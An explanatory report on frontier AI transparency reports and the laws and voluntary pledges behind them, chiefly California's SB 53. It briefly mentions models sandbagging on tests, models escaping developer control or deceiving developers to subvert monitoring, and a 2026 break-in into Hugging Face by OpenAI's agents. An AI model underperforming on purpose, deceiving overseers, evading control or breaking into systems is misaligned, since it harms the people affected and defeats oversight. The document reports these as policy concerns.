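# Mandatory transparency reports from frontier AI developers as a source of information for governments

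## What are frontier model transparency reports, and why do governments want them?

A frontier model transparency report is a document in which the developer of one of the most advanced AI models describes the model, the tests it ran for dangerous abilities, and the results. Several large developers published such reports before any law required them to. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require developers to write these reports or similar documents. Governments want them because the companies that build the newest models hold most of the direct evidence about what those models can do.

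### Frontier models and capability evaluations

Developers train foundation models on a broad range of data so that one model can serve many purposes, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier models as the most capable foundation models at a given time. Legislators needed a measurable criterion, and in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) they chose computing power. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive's copy of the statute, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) for training, including any later fine-tuning.

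A model can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. Developers can now make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer while it answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a threshold based on training doesn't count this extra computing. The threshold therefore helps determine who must report, but it doesn't measure what their models can do.

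Officials care most about a model's abilities in hacking and biology, and about how long it can work on its own, because of the harms they fear. SB 53 covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

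Developers investigate these things by running capability evaluations, in which they set the model tasks and score the results. The simplest kind works like an exam. For example, testers put hard virology questions to a model and to trained virologists, then compare the scores. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which o3, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken, outperformed 94% of expert virologists.

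A model that beats specialists on a written exam probably knows a great deal of virology, but the exam does not establish whether it could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. Bengio and colleagues note that models can reach right answers to multiple-choice questions by shortcuts, which inflates scores. Scores can also be too low. In experiments, researchers have seen models underperform on tests, a pattern they call sandbagging. Results also depend on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance.

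Developers tie evaluations to decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. For example, Google reported in its 2025 documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, quoted by Bommasani and colleagues, that the model had passed an "early warning" mark for help with cyberattacks, and that revised versions might reach the critical level within a few months. Officials could not have learned this from casual use of the model.

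### Why trying the public model is not enough

Casual use is a reasonably good way to learn about a model's everyday abilities. Anyone can ask a chatbot to summarise a bill and judge the summary. It works badly for hacking and biology, because developers use safeguards to restrict public access to those abilities. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its system passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). An official who typed one of those requests into Fable 5 would have learned about Opus 4.8 instead.

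Anthropic gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Earlier that year, according to CyberScoop, company executives had said that Mythos was too capable of harm to release publicly, so for a time the public had no version to try. Anthropic has kept the two versions separate. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model, offered as Fable to everyone and as Mythos to organisations that apply for access and work in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

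Long autonomous tasks are also hard to observe. Anthropic says that in testing before release, the 5.2 models took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. A tester can't discover an ability like that in conversation. They have to supply tools, a working environment, many hours of running time and a way to score the outcome, and repeat the run often enough to tell skill from luck. Judging the results also takes expertise. A civil servant who is impressed by a laboratory protocol may not be able to tell whether it contains an error that a virologist would spot at once.

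Some governments have people who can run such tests. Britain's AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 advanced models since November 2023, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, and has shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies. This capacity varies between governments. In California, the confidential reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes.

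### The information gap

Economists call it an information asymmetry when one party knows much more than the other, and Bengio and colleagues apply the term to AI. A developer knows what data went into a model, what safety problems arose during development and how the model scored on internal tests, while outsiders know only what the developer publishes and what they can learn from using the product. Outsiders cannot close the gap by building a comparable model, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Leading companies also run internal systems more capable than any they have released.

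The gap is widest for models that companies use only internally. Once a company sells a model, users complain about it, researchers test it and competitors analyse it, and a regulator can follow all this without the company's help. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that purely internal use produces no such outside evidence. Regulators cannot reliably work out on their own which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them. These systems may also be riskier, because developers often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and a company may let an internal model read its private code or start new training runs. Kwon and Casper contrast regulators' limited view of internal AI systems with their access in nuclear power, where American regulators keep inspectors on site, and in medicines, where companies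 must submit trial protocols before and during testing.

Developers also have more expertise than governments. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should implement its law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) assume that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge. Officials may therefore depend on a developer both for test results and for help in understanding them.

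The California Report is an example of this dependence. The governor had asked Bommasani and other scholars for independent advice, but to show that risks had grown by the middle of 2025, they relied heavily on what companies had published about their own models. OpenAI had rated its risk levels "Medium" for weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. These disclosures were useful, but they were voluntary, and each company had decided what to include.

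### The evidence dilemma and "trust but verify"

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting on limited evidence may entrench rules that do nothing or do harm, while waiting for proof may leave the public exposed if AI abilities jump suddenly. The dilemma does not go away by itself, because major legislation typically takes years and the best models improve from month to month.

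In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill on the largest models, and asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of how the state should proceed. The resulting California Report, published in June 2025, recommends policies that generate evidence: public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful events. Its motto is "trust but verify", meaning that government should draw on what developers know about their own technology, and someone independent should be able to confirm what they say.

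Most of the argument for the second half of the motto comes from history. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research into their products, and energy companies did not fully share what they knew about climate change with policymakers. Bommasani and colleagues argue that outsiders need another way to get the facts when the only people with the data also have a commercial interest in it. They do not attribute the tobacco and energy companies' motives to AI companies.

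They also say the reports would help governments in particular to buy AI systems with proper care, judge whether the industry's safety practices leave a need for further rules, and target limited enforcement resources better. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers because it would also help researchers study the risks.

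The usual objections are that disclosure gives away trade secrets, exposes weaknesses to attackers, compels speech and slows companies down. Bommasani and colleagues reply that disclosure norms in this young industry are still so undeveloped that companies could disclose more with little or no harm to these interests, and that companies already produce much of the information for their own use. The reply is convincing for facts that competitors already know or that a company can give to an agency in confidence, but less convincing for detailed results from testing models on biological weapons, because the details that would persuade a sceptical reader might also help someone with bad intentions.

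Other critics worry that disclosure achieves too little. They call the result "transparency washing", meaning that developers publish plenty of documents without changing their conduct. The California Report concedes much of this. It treats transparency as a means to accountability that often falls short without separate verification. It adds that developers can disclose only what they know, and that they do not fully understand their models' risks on their own. It therefore emphasises third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test a model or check the developer's claims.

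Three months later, the California legislature passed SB 53 and stated its reasons in the statute. It found that major developers already routinely published safety documents, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. It concluded that reporting had to be "mandatory, standardized, and objective".

California's SB 53 made these reports mandatory, but it does not standardize them or require independent audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis from the last days of the debate, explains that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and that its backers dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030 to meet opponents' concerns. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still regard SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law because it gives public bodies some power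 to check companies' claims, but they also say that California will need to strengthen its means of evaluation.

### Five documents

"Transparency report" can loosely refer to five documents, which differ in author, audience and timing. The dates below for the Model Report come from the EU's rules, and the rest come from SB 53. New York and Illinois have similar laws.

| Document | Author | Audience | Timing |
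|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developer | Public | Standing document; review at least once a year |
| System card or transparency report | Frontier developer | Public | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Confidential risk summary | Large frontier developer | Cal OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Model Report | Developer that has signed the EU code of practice | AI Office of the European Commission | When the developer places the model on the market |
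| Incident report | Frontier developer | Cal OES; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger |

California defines a large frontier developer as one whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Its safety framework describes how it will assess and limit severe risks in general. The framework includes the company's capability thresholds, but not whether a given model has crossed one.

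A system card is a document that developers publish with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Developers may meet California's transparency report requirement by including the required contents in the system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for instance, covers the public and restricted forms of one model. The EU's Model Report similarly covers the safety and security of a single model, but it is written for a regulator.

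The confidential risk summary covers internal use, the part of a developer's activity that outsiders see least. According to the committee's analysis, legislators first meant these assessments to be public, but made them confidential before the final vote. Cal OES receives only summaries, and Kwon and Casper note that the company keeps the underlying test data. An incident report may reveal an ability that nobody had tested for, but only after something has gone wrong.

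### What an official needs from a report

Officials may need these documents to decide whether to warn hospitals and power companies about a new hacking ability, buy a system, or propose a stricter law. The test of each of the five documents is whether it lets officials form a correct belief about what a model can do, early enough to act. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly asks whether the reports will carry meaningful information or drift toward boilerplate, and whether regulators can keep up with models that change every month.

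It helps to split the question into four tests, and the virology exam can serve to illustrate them.

- **Relevance:** the evidence has to bear on the ability that worries the official. An exam score is evidence of knowledge. Someone concerned about amateurs making weapons would rather see what amateurs managed to do with the model's help.
- **Completeness:** the report has to include whatever would change a careful reader's mind, such as a second test that went worse, or a stronger model that the company keeps for itself. SB 53 lets developers black out trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, provided they describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns allow.
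- **Checkability:** somebody other than the developer has to be able to confirm the result, by repeating the test or at least by inspecting the questions, the settings and the raw answers.
- **Timeliness:** the report has to arrive while the official still has a choice to make. California lets a developer publish on the day of release, so an official may read about a dangerous ability in the same hour as everyone who can now use the model, and after the company's own staff have worked with it for months.

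## What did voluntary commitments deliver before reporting became law?

Before legislatures made reporting compulsory, governments asked companies to report voluntarily. From 2023 onwards, developers made promises to the White House, the British and South Korean governments, and the G7. For about a year, an American executive order made part of the White House promise a legal duty.

### The White House commitments, July 2023

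On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments. Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple followed in July 2024.

Today's transparency report developed from the sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), under which the companies would publish a report with every significant new public release. Each report should include the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. In the first commitment, the companies also agreed to test for specific risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking ability,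 and a model's capacity to copy itself.

A company could keep this promise and still publish rather little. It had to disclose tests of dangerous abilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and it made that judgement itself. The promise covered only public releases, not models kept inside the company, and only models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. It is unclear whether the frontier stays fixed at July 2023 or moves. If it stays fixed, almost every flagship model since 2024 is covered, but if it moves, a company that releases the second-best model in the world does not have to publish a report on it.

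The companies addressed these reports to the public, and no agency was responsible for receiving or checking them. The companies did promise to share information about emerging dangers through a common forum and to engage with governments "as appropriate". Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that the pledges did not settle who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. A company that broke its commitments risked embarrassment. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" and said new laws and enforcement would have to follow.

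The companies kept their promises unevenly. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%.

### Executive Order 14110, October 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 under the Defense Production Act, which presidents routinely use to direct companies for national security. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) described the order as codifying the July pledges. That is roughly accurate for testing, but the order also changed who would receive the information and when.

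Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly meaning powerful general models that could seriously threaten security. Until officials wrote a better definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. California later adopted the 10^26 figure.

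Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

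The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to hand over any red-teaming results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

The order gave officials more time to act than anything in the pledges did, because a company had to report a training run while still planning it, before the model existed. But the order did not prescribe a minimum set of tests, so a company that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons had no results to report.

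The order was also aimed at the next generation of models, with a threshold above the compute used to train the models of the day. By Meta's own figures, it trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the amount that triggered the duty.

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (January 2024) stated that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports, "especially AI safety test results". The executive order did not require the department to publish the reports, so outsiders have little basis for judging how complete they were.

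In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security then proposed a rule under which companies would report every quarter on their plans for the following six months. *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, says the bureau would then send each company follow-up questions, which no voluntary scheme had provided for. Reporting would have been mandatory for any American person or organisation that developed, acquired or possessed advanced models and computing clusters, according to *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, by the law firm Hinckley Allen.

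The bureau never finalised the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The federal duty had lasted less than fifteen months, and Trump could end it without Congress because his predecessor had created it by executive order.

### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

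While the American order was still in force, sixteen companies made a different kind of promise at the AI summit in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments announced it on 21 May 2024. The signatories included France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu AI, and Elon Musk's xAI, which had not joined the White House commitments.

The White House pledge was mainly about individual models. At Seoul the companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In its framework, each company would say what level of severe risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute highlights the most demanding part, a commitment not to develop models that fail to meet these standards. Companies could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but they were supposed to share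 more with trusted bodies, including their home governments.

Each company set its own thresholds. Governments had only begun to work on common ones. According to the law firm Freshfields, 27 countries and the EU agreed at the same summit to cooperate on identifying them. No one could penalise a company that missed the deadline or wrote a weak framework. *New voluntary commitments*, an early reaction on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the promise but doubted that anyone would check. It complained that people noticed which companies had safety plans but almost entirely ignored what was in them.

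The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs the Seoul Commitment Tracker, which graded each company's written policy and, where there was evidence of it, the policy's implementation. In February 2025, the group reported that most of the sixteen companies, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the Seoul commitment (The Midas Project, 2025).

That standard is strict, and it groups different failures together. Meta had published a framework that month, Mistral had published none, and xAI had published only a draft that applied to future models it was not yet developing. xAI promised a revised version within three months, missed that date too, and finished the document in August. The grades also reflect one advocacy group's opinion of what a good policy contains. A count of documents is less open to dispute. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison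 by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies, when twenty had signed.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework, February 2025

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 started a parallel scheme called the Hiroshima AI Process. It produced a voluntary code of conduct that October. One of the code's eleven actions, public reporting of a system's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, closely follows the sixth White House commitment.

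The G7 asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to find out whether companies were following the code. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework, essentially a long questionnaire in which companies describe how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers online. Twenty organisations took part in the first round that spring, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and many Japanese firms.

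The questionnaire makes companies easier to compare because they all answer the same questions. But the questions are mostly about how an organisation works. A company can spend several pages explaining how it tests for hacking ability without giving any results, so an official would learn very little about what the newest model can do. Companies face no penalty for declining to take part or for answering vaguely.

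### Late, thin and missing system cards in 2025

By early 2025 the largest developers had made some form of promise to report on their models, and three releases that year tested whether they would keep it.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a system card and opened it to free users within days. Google said that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. A short card appeared on 16 April. Critics pointed out that it did not mention Google's safety framework, so readers could not tell whether the model had come near any of the framework's thresholds. Google supplied that information in later documentation, including the "early warning" result on cyberattacks that Bommasani and colleagues quoted. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.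 Google replied that it was meeting them and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

The dispute is about what counts as a release. Once anyone can open a model in a browser, the label "experimental" hardly matters to a government that wants to know what people can do with it, though Google could argue that an experiment is not a finished product. The early-warning result was probably the most useful information Google had for officials about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they received it after the public had the model.

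OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. This may well have complied with the wording of the White House pledge, if "frontier" is read as a threshold that rises as models improve. But OpenAI alone decided whether its model was powerful enough to report on.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and presented it as the most intelligent model in the world, so it could hardly have used OpenAI's explanation. There was no system card. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, wrote that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the company did not publish results until 20 August, six weeks after the release. Researchers at rival companies criticised the omission in public.

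No regulator at the time could fine a company for a late or missing card, so in all three cases the only pressure came from journalists, researchers and politicians. That pressure seems to have had some effect, since Google and xAI eventually published their cards.

### What the pledges achieved

Judging the pledges only by these failures would be unfair. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* lists broken promises, but it also quotes people who thought the commitments were a good first step. The commitments were quicker and more flexible than legislation, and they let policymakers see how a possible rule worked in practice before writing it into law. The White House text supports the view that they were a first step, because it says the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

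It is only partly true that the pledges created the safety framework and the system card. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the White House announcement, and according to METR, companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul commitments. The pledges made these practices, which a few careful companies had already adopted, normal for a much larger group. California's legislators could therefore require a framework and a report on each new model in SB 53 without inventing either document, and companies could not easily call the burden impossible when they had already accepted it in public.

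The pledges also gave critics a standard for judging developers. Critics could call Gemini's model card late only because Google had promised to publish one.

### The new pledges of 2026

Companies kept making voluntary commitments after reporting became law. On 29 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the heads or founders of several large AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its formal name as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories. The signatories agreed to adopt strong internal controls and have an independent outside auditor assess whether the controls work.

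The self-policing accord calls for an outside auditor, which is more than the 2023 pledges asked for. But according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the auditors' reports go to a committee of each company's own board. A government could learn from the reports only if the company chose to share them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

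Six weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The declaration stayed open for others to sign. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits Sakana AI, one of the ten companies.

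The developers commit to "disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks", without exceptions in that clause. Their commitment to outside testing is much weaker. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently allows no outside evaluation could plausibly cite that as its existing practice. Elsewhere in the declaration, the signatories accept independent third-party evaluation in firmer terms, under the oversight of national authorities, and agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Such publication would help officials compare models, if it happens, but the declaration sets no date for it.

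CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The signatories did not agree on any shared limits on risk. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. xAI is not on the published lists of signatories either, so the developers of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 have not made the Call's promise to disclose what their models can do.

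## What do California, New York and Illinois require developers to disclose?

The California, New York and Illinois laws are binding, unlike the Paris Call, which Google, Meta and xAI could stay out of. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect a year later, though Illinois's most demanding duties don't apply until 2028. Both states copied much of their wording from California, so SB 53 merits the closest reading. When Governor Newsom signed it, DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that it would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

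### How SB 1047 shrank into SB 53

SB 53 was the result of two rounds of cuts. The first began with SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024 and Newsom vetoed. That bill would have regulated what developers do as well as what they disclose. According to a September 2025 summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have needed safety protocols before training a frontier model, including the ability to shut it down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance against standards set by a new Board of Frontier Models, and the Attorney General could have asked for unredacted records. If a model caused death or serious damage, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

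Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, dropped most of the controls on conduct but kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, so the objection applies to it too. The legislature partly conceded this, finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that California may then need another law.

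The second round of cuts was made to SB 53 itself. The July 2025 draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed that month, would have required developers to publish the results of their risk assessments, not just summaries. Developers would also have had to disclose how much access outside testers had before release, whether those testers were independent, and whether the company had limited what testers could tell officials or the public. If a release would pose a catastrophic risk, the company would have had to explain why it was going ahead. The committee then proposed adding annual audits from 2030 and an express duty to disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold.

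The bill's backers had removed much of this by September. They dropped the audits, made the assessments of internal use confidential, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The Assembly then passed the bill 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

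For an official trying to learn what a model can do, the removal of detailed disclosure about outside testers may matter more than the smaller fine. The enacted law requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", so a company could report that two outside organisations had tested its model without disclosing that they had three days to do it.

### The smallest report that complies

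SB 53 sets two tiers of developer. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in revenue count as large, and a laboratory owned by a major technology company must include its parent's revenue.

Take a hypothetical start-up with revenue of $300 million. It trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and its own tests suggest that the model can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. On or before the day of release, the start-up has to publish a transparency report containing:

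- the address of its website;
- a way for people to contact it;
- the release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the types of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

The required disclosures fit on half a page and include no evidence of what the model can do. The start-up doesn't have to run the virus test, or mention it if it does.

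The developer must also report critical safety incidents, and it may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. Advertising the model as harmless would probably break the law. But the developer can lawfully publish the seven items without mentioning the virus, because the ban applies only to statements. Even a lie would bring no fine under SB 53, because the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so the Attorney General would have to rely on some other law.

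This will probably be rare, because training at this scale is expensive. But a start-up can raise the money from investors before it has many customers, and the revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A company whose sales rose sharply in January could therefore release models under the lighter rules for the rest of that year.

### What a large developer adds

A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics:

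1. using national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
2. setting capability thresholds and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards in response to those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
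7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The legislature specified the topics and let the companies decide the content. Each company chooses its own thresholds and may express them in words instead of numbers. The Assembly committee interpreted the requirement as a duty to explain "whether and how" the company manages these risks, so a company that uses no outside testers could arguably comply by saying so.

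Still, the framework is legally binding, unlike the Seoul promises. The company must follow what it has written and can be penalized if it doesn't. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Officials can therefore compare versions and see, for instance, that a company has raised the level of hacking ability at which it promises stronger safeguards. This helps them understand the company's standards, but they learn little from it about any particular model.

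Besides the seven basic items, a large developer's transparency report for a model must summarize the catastrophic risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, their results, the involvement of third-party evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow the framework for that model.

The word "summaries" gives companies wide discretion over what they report. SB 53 prescribes no tests and does not require scores, test questions or an account of elicitation. Suppose a company wrote: "We assessed the model for help with biological weapons under our framework. It did not reach our threshold. An outside organisation took part." The Attorney General might argue that these three sentences say too little to comply, but the statute sets no minimum length or level of detail. In the legislature's words, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed the industry's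 best practices.

SB 53 requires a company to summarise only the assessments it conducted under its framework. If its researchers discover a worrying model ability in an unrelated experiment, the law doesn't clearly oblige the company to include the finding in its report.

Companies also have some control over when a report is due, because each describes in its framework how it decides whether a modified model has changed enough to need a new one. Many small updates could add up to a considerable change before any one of them requires a report. Companies have less leeway over what counts as deployment, which means making a model available to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A model that never leaves the company needs no report, but on a plain reading, a restricted release to selected customers, such as Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 to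 cyberdefenders, requires one just as a public launch does.

### Redactions and false statements

SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted version for five years. Unlike the vetoed SB 1047, it does not give officials the right to request that version, though the Attorney General could presumably seek it in a lawsuit.

The ban on false statements is the law's main protection against dishonest reports. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about how far they have followed their own frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

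Some exception of this kind is hard to avoid. Testers can honestly conclude that a model is weak at hacking, and an outsider with better prompts can show otherwise a month later. Without the exception, companies might publish as few conclusions as possible. But with it, a report can be wrong about what a model can do without breaking the law. To win a case, the Attorney General would need evidence of what the company knew or should have known, and the company usually holds that evidence.

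### Internal use and critical safety incidents

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which is one of two kinds of information that go to the state in confidence. Summaries are due every three months unless the company notifies Cal OES in writing of a different schedule, which Cal OES does not have to approve. The summaries can cover a model months before its release, so they could give officials the early notice that transparency reports don't. However, a company has to summarize only the assessments it has made, and it describes in its own framework how it makes them.

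The other is the report of a critical safety incident, which every frontier developer owes. California recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without authorisation, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
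- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

Most of these definitions require that someone was hurt. The July draft counted any unauthorised access to a model's weights. Under the enacted law, if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have no duty to report it unless the theft injured someone or caused catastrophic harm. Only the deception category clearly covers a near miss. An AI-driven break-in without casualties or enormous losses, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face seems to have been, would have to fit that category to be reportable.

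The 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, and the 24-hour rule applies when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. On its reporting form, Cal OES asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Developers who learn more may file an amended report but don't have to.

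### Where the information goes inside government

Companies post their transparency reports and safety frameworks on their websites. The documents have no official recipient, so state officials find them there like anyone else. SB 53 doesn't instruct any agency to read them, although the Attorney General would have to read them to enforce the law.

Developers submit the confidential documents through a secure portal, which accepts both incident reports and internal-use summaries. Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, links to the portal. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES is required to review only developers' reports.

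Cal OES or the Attorney General may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. They may also share, on the same terms, reports from employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 53 protects these employees if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised totals on incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for employee reports.

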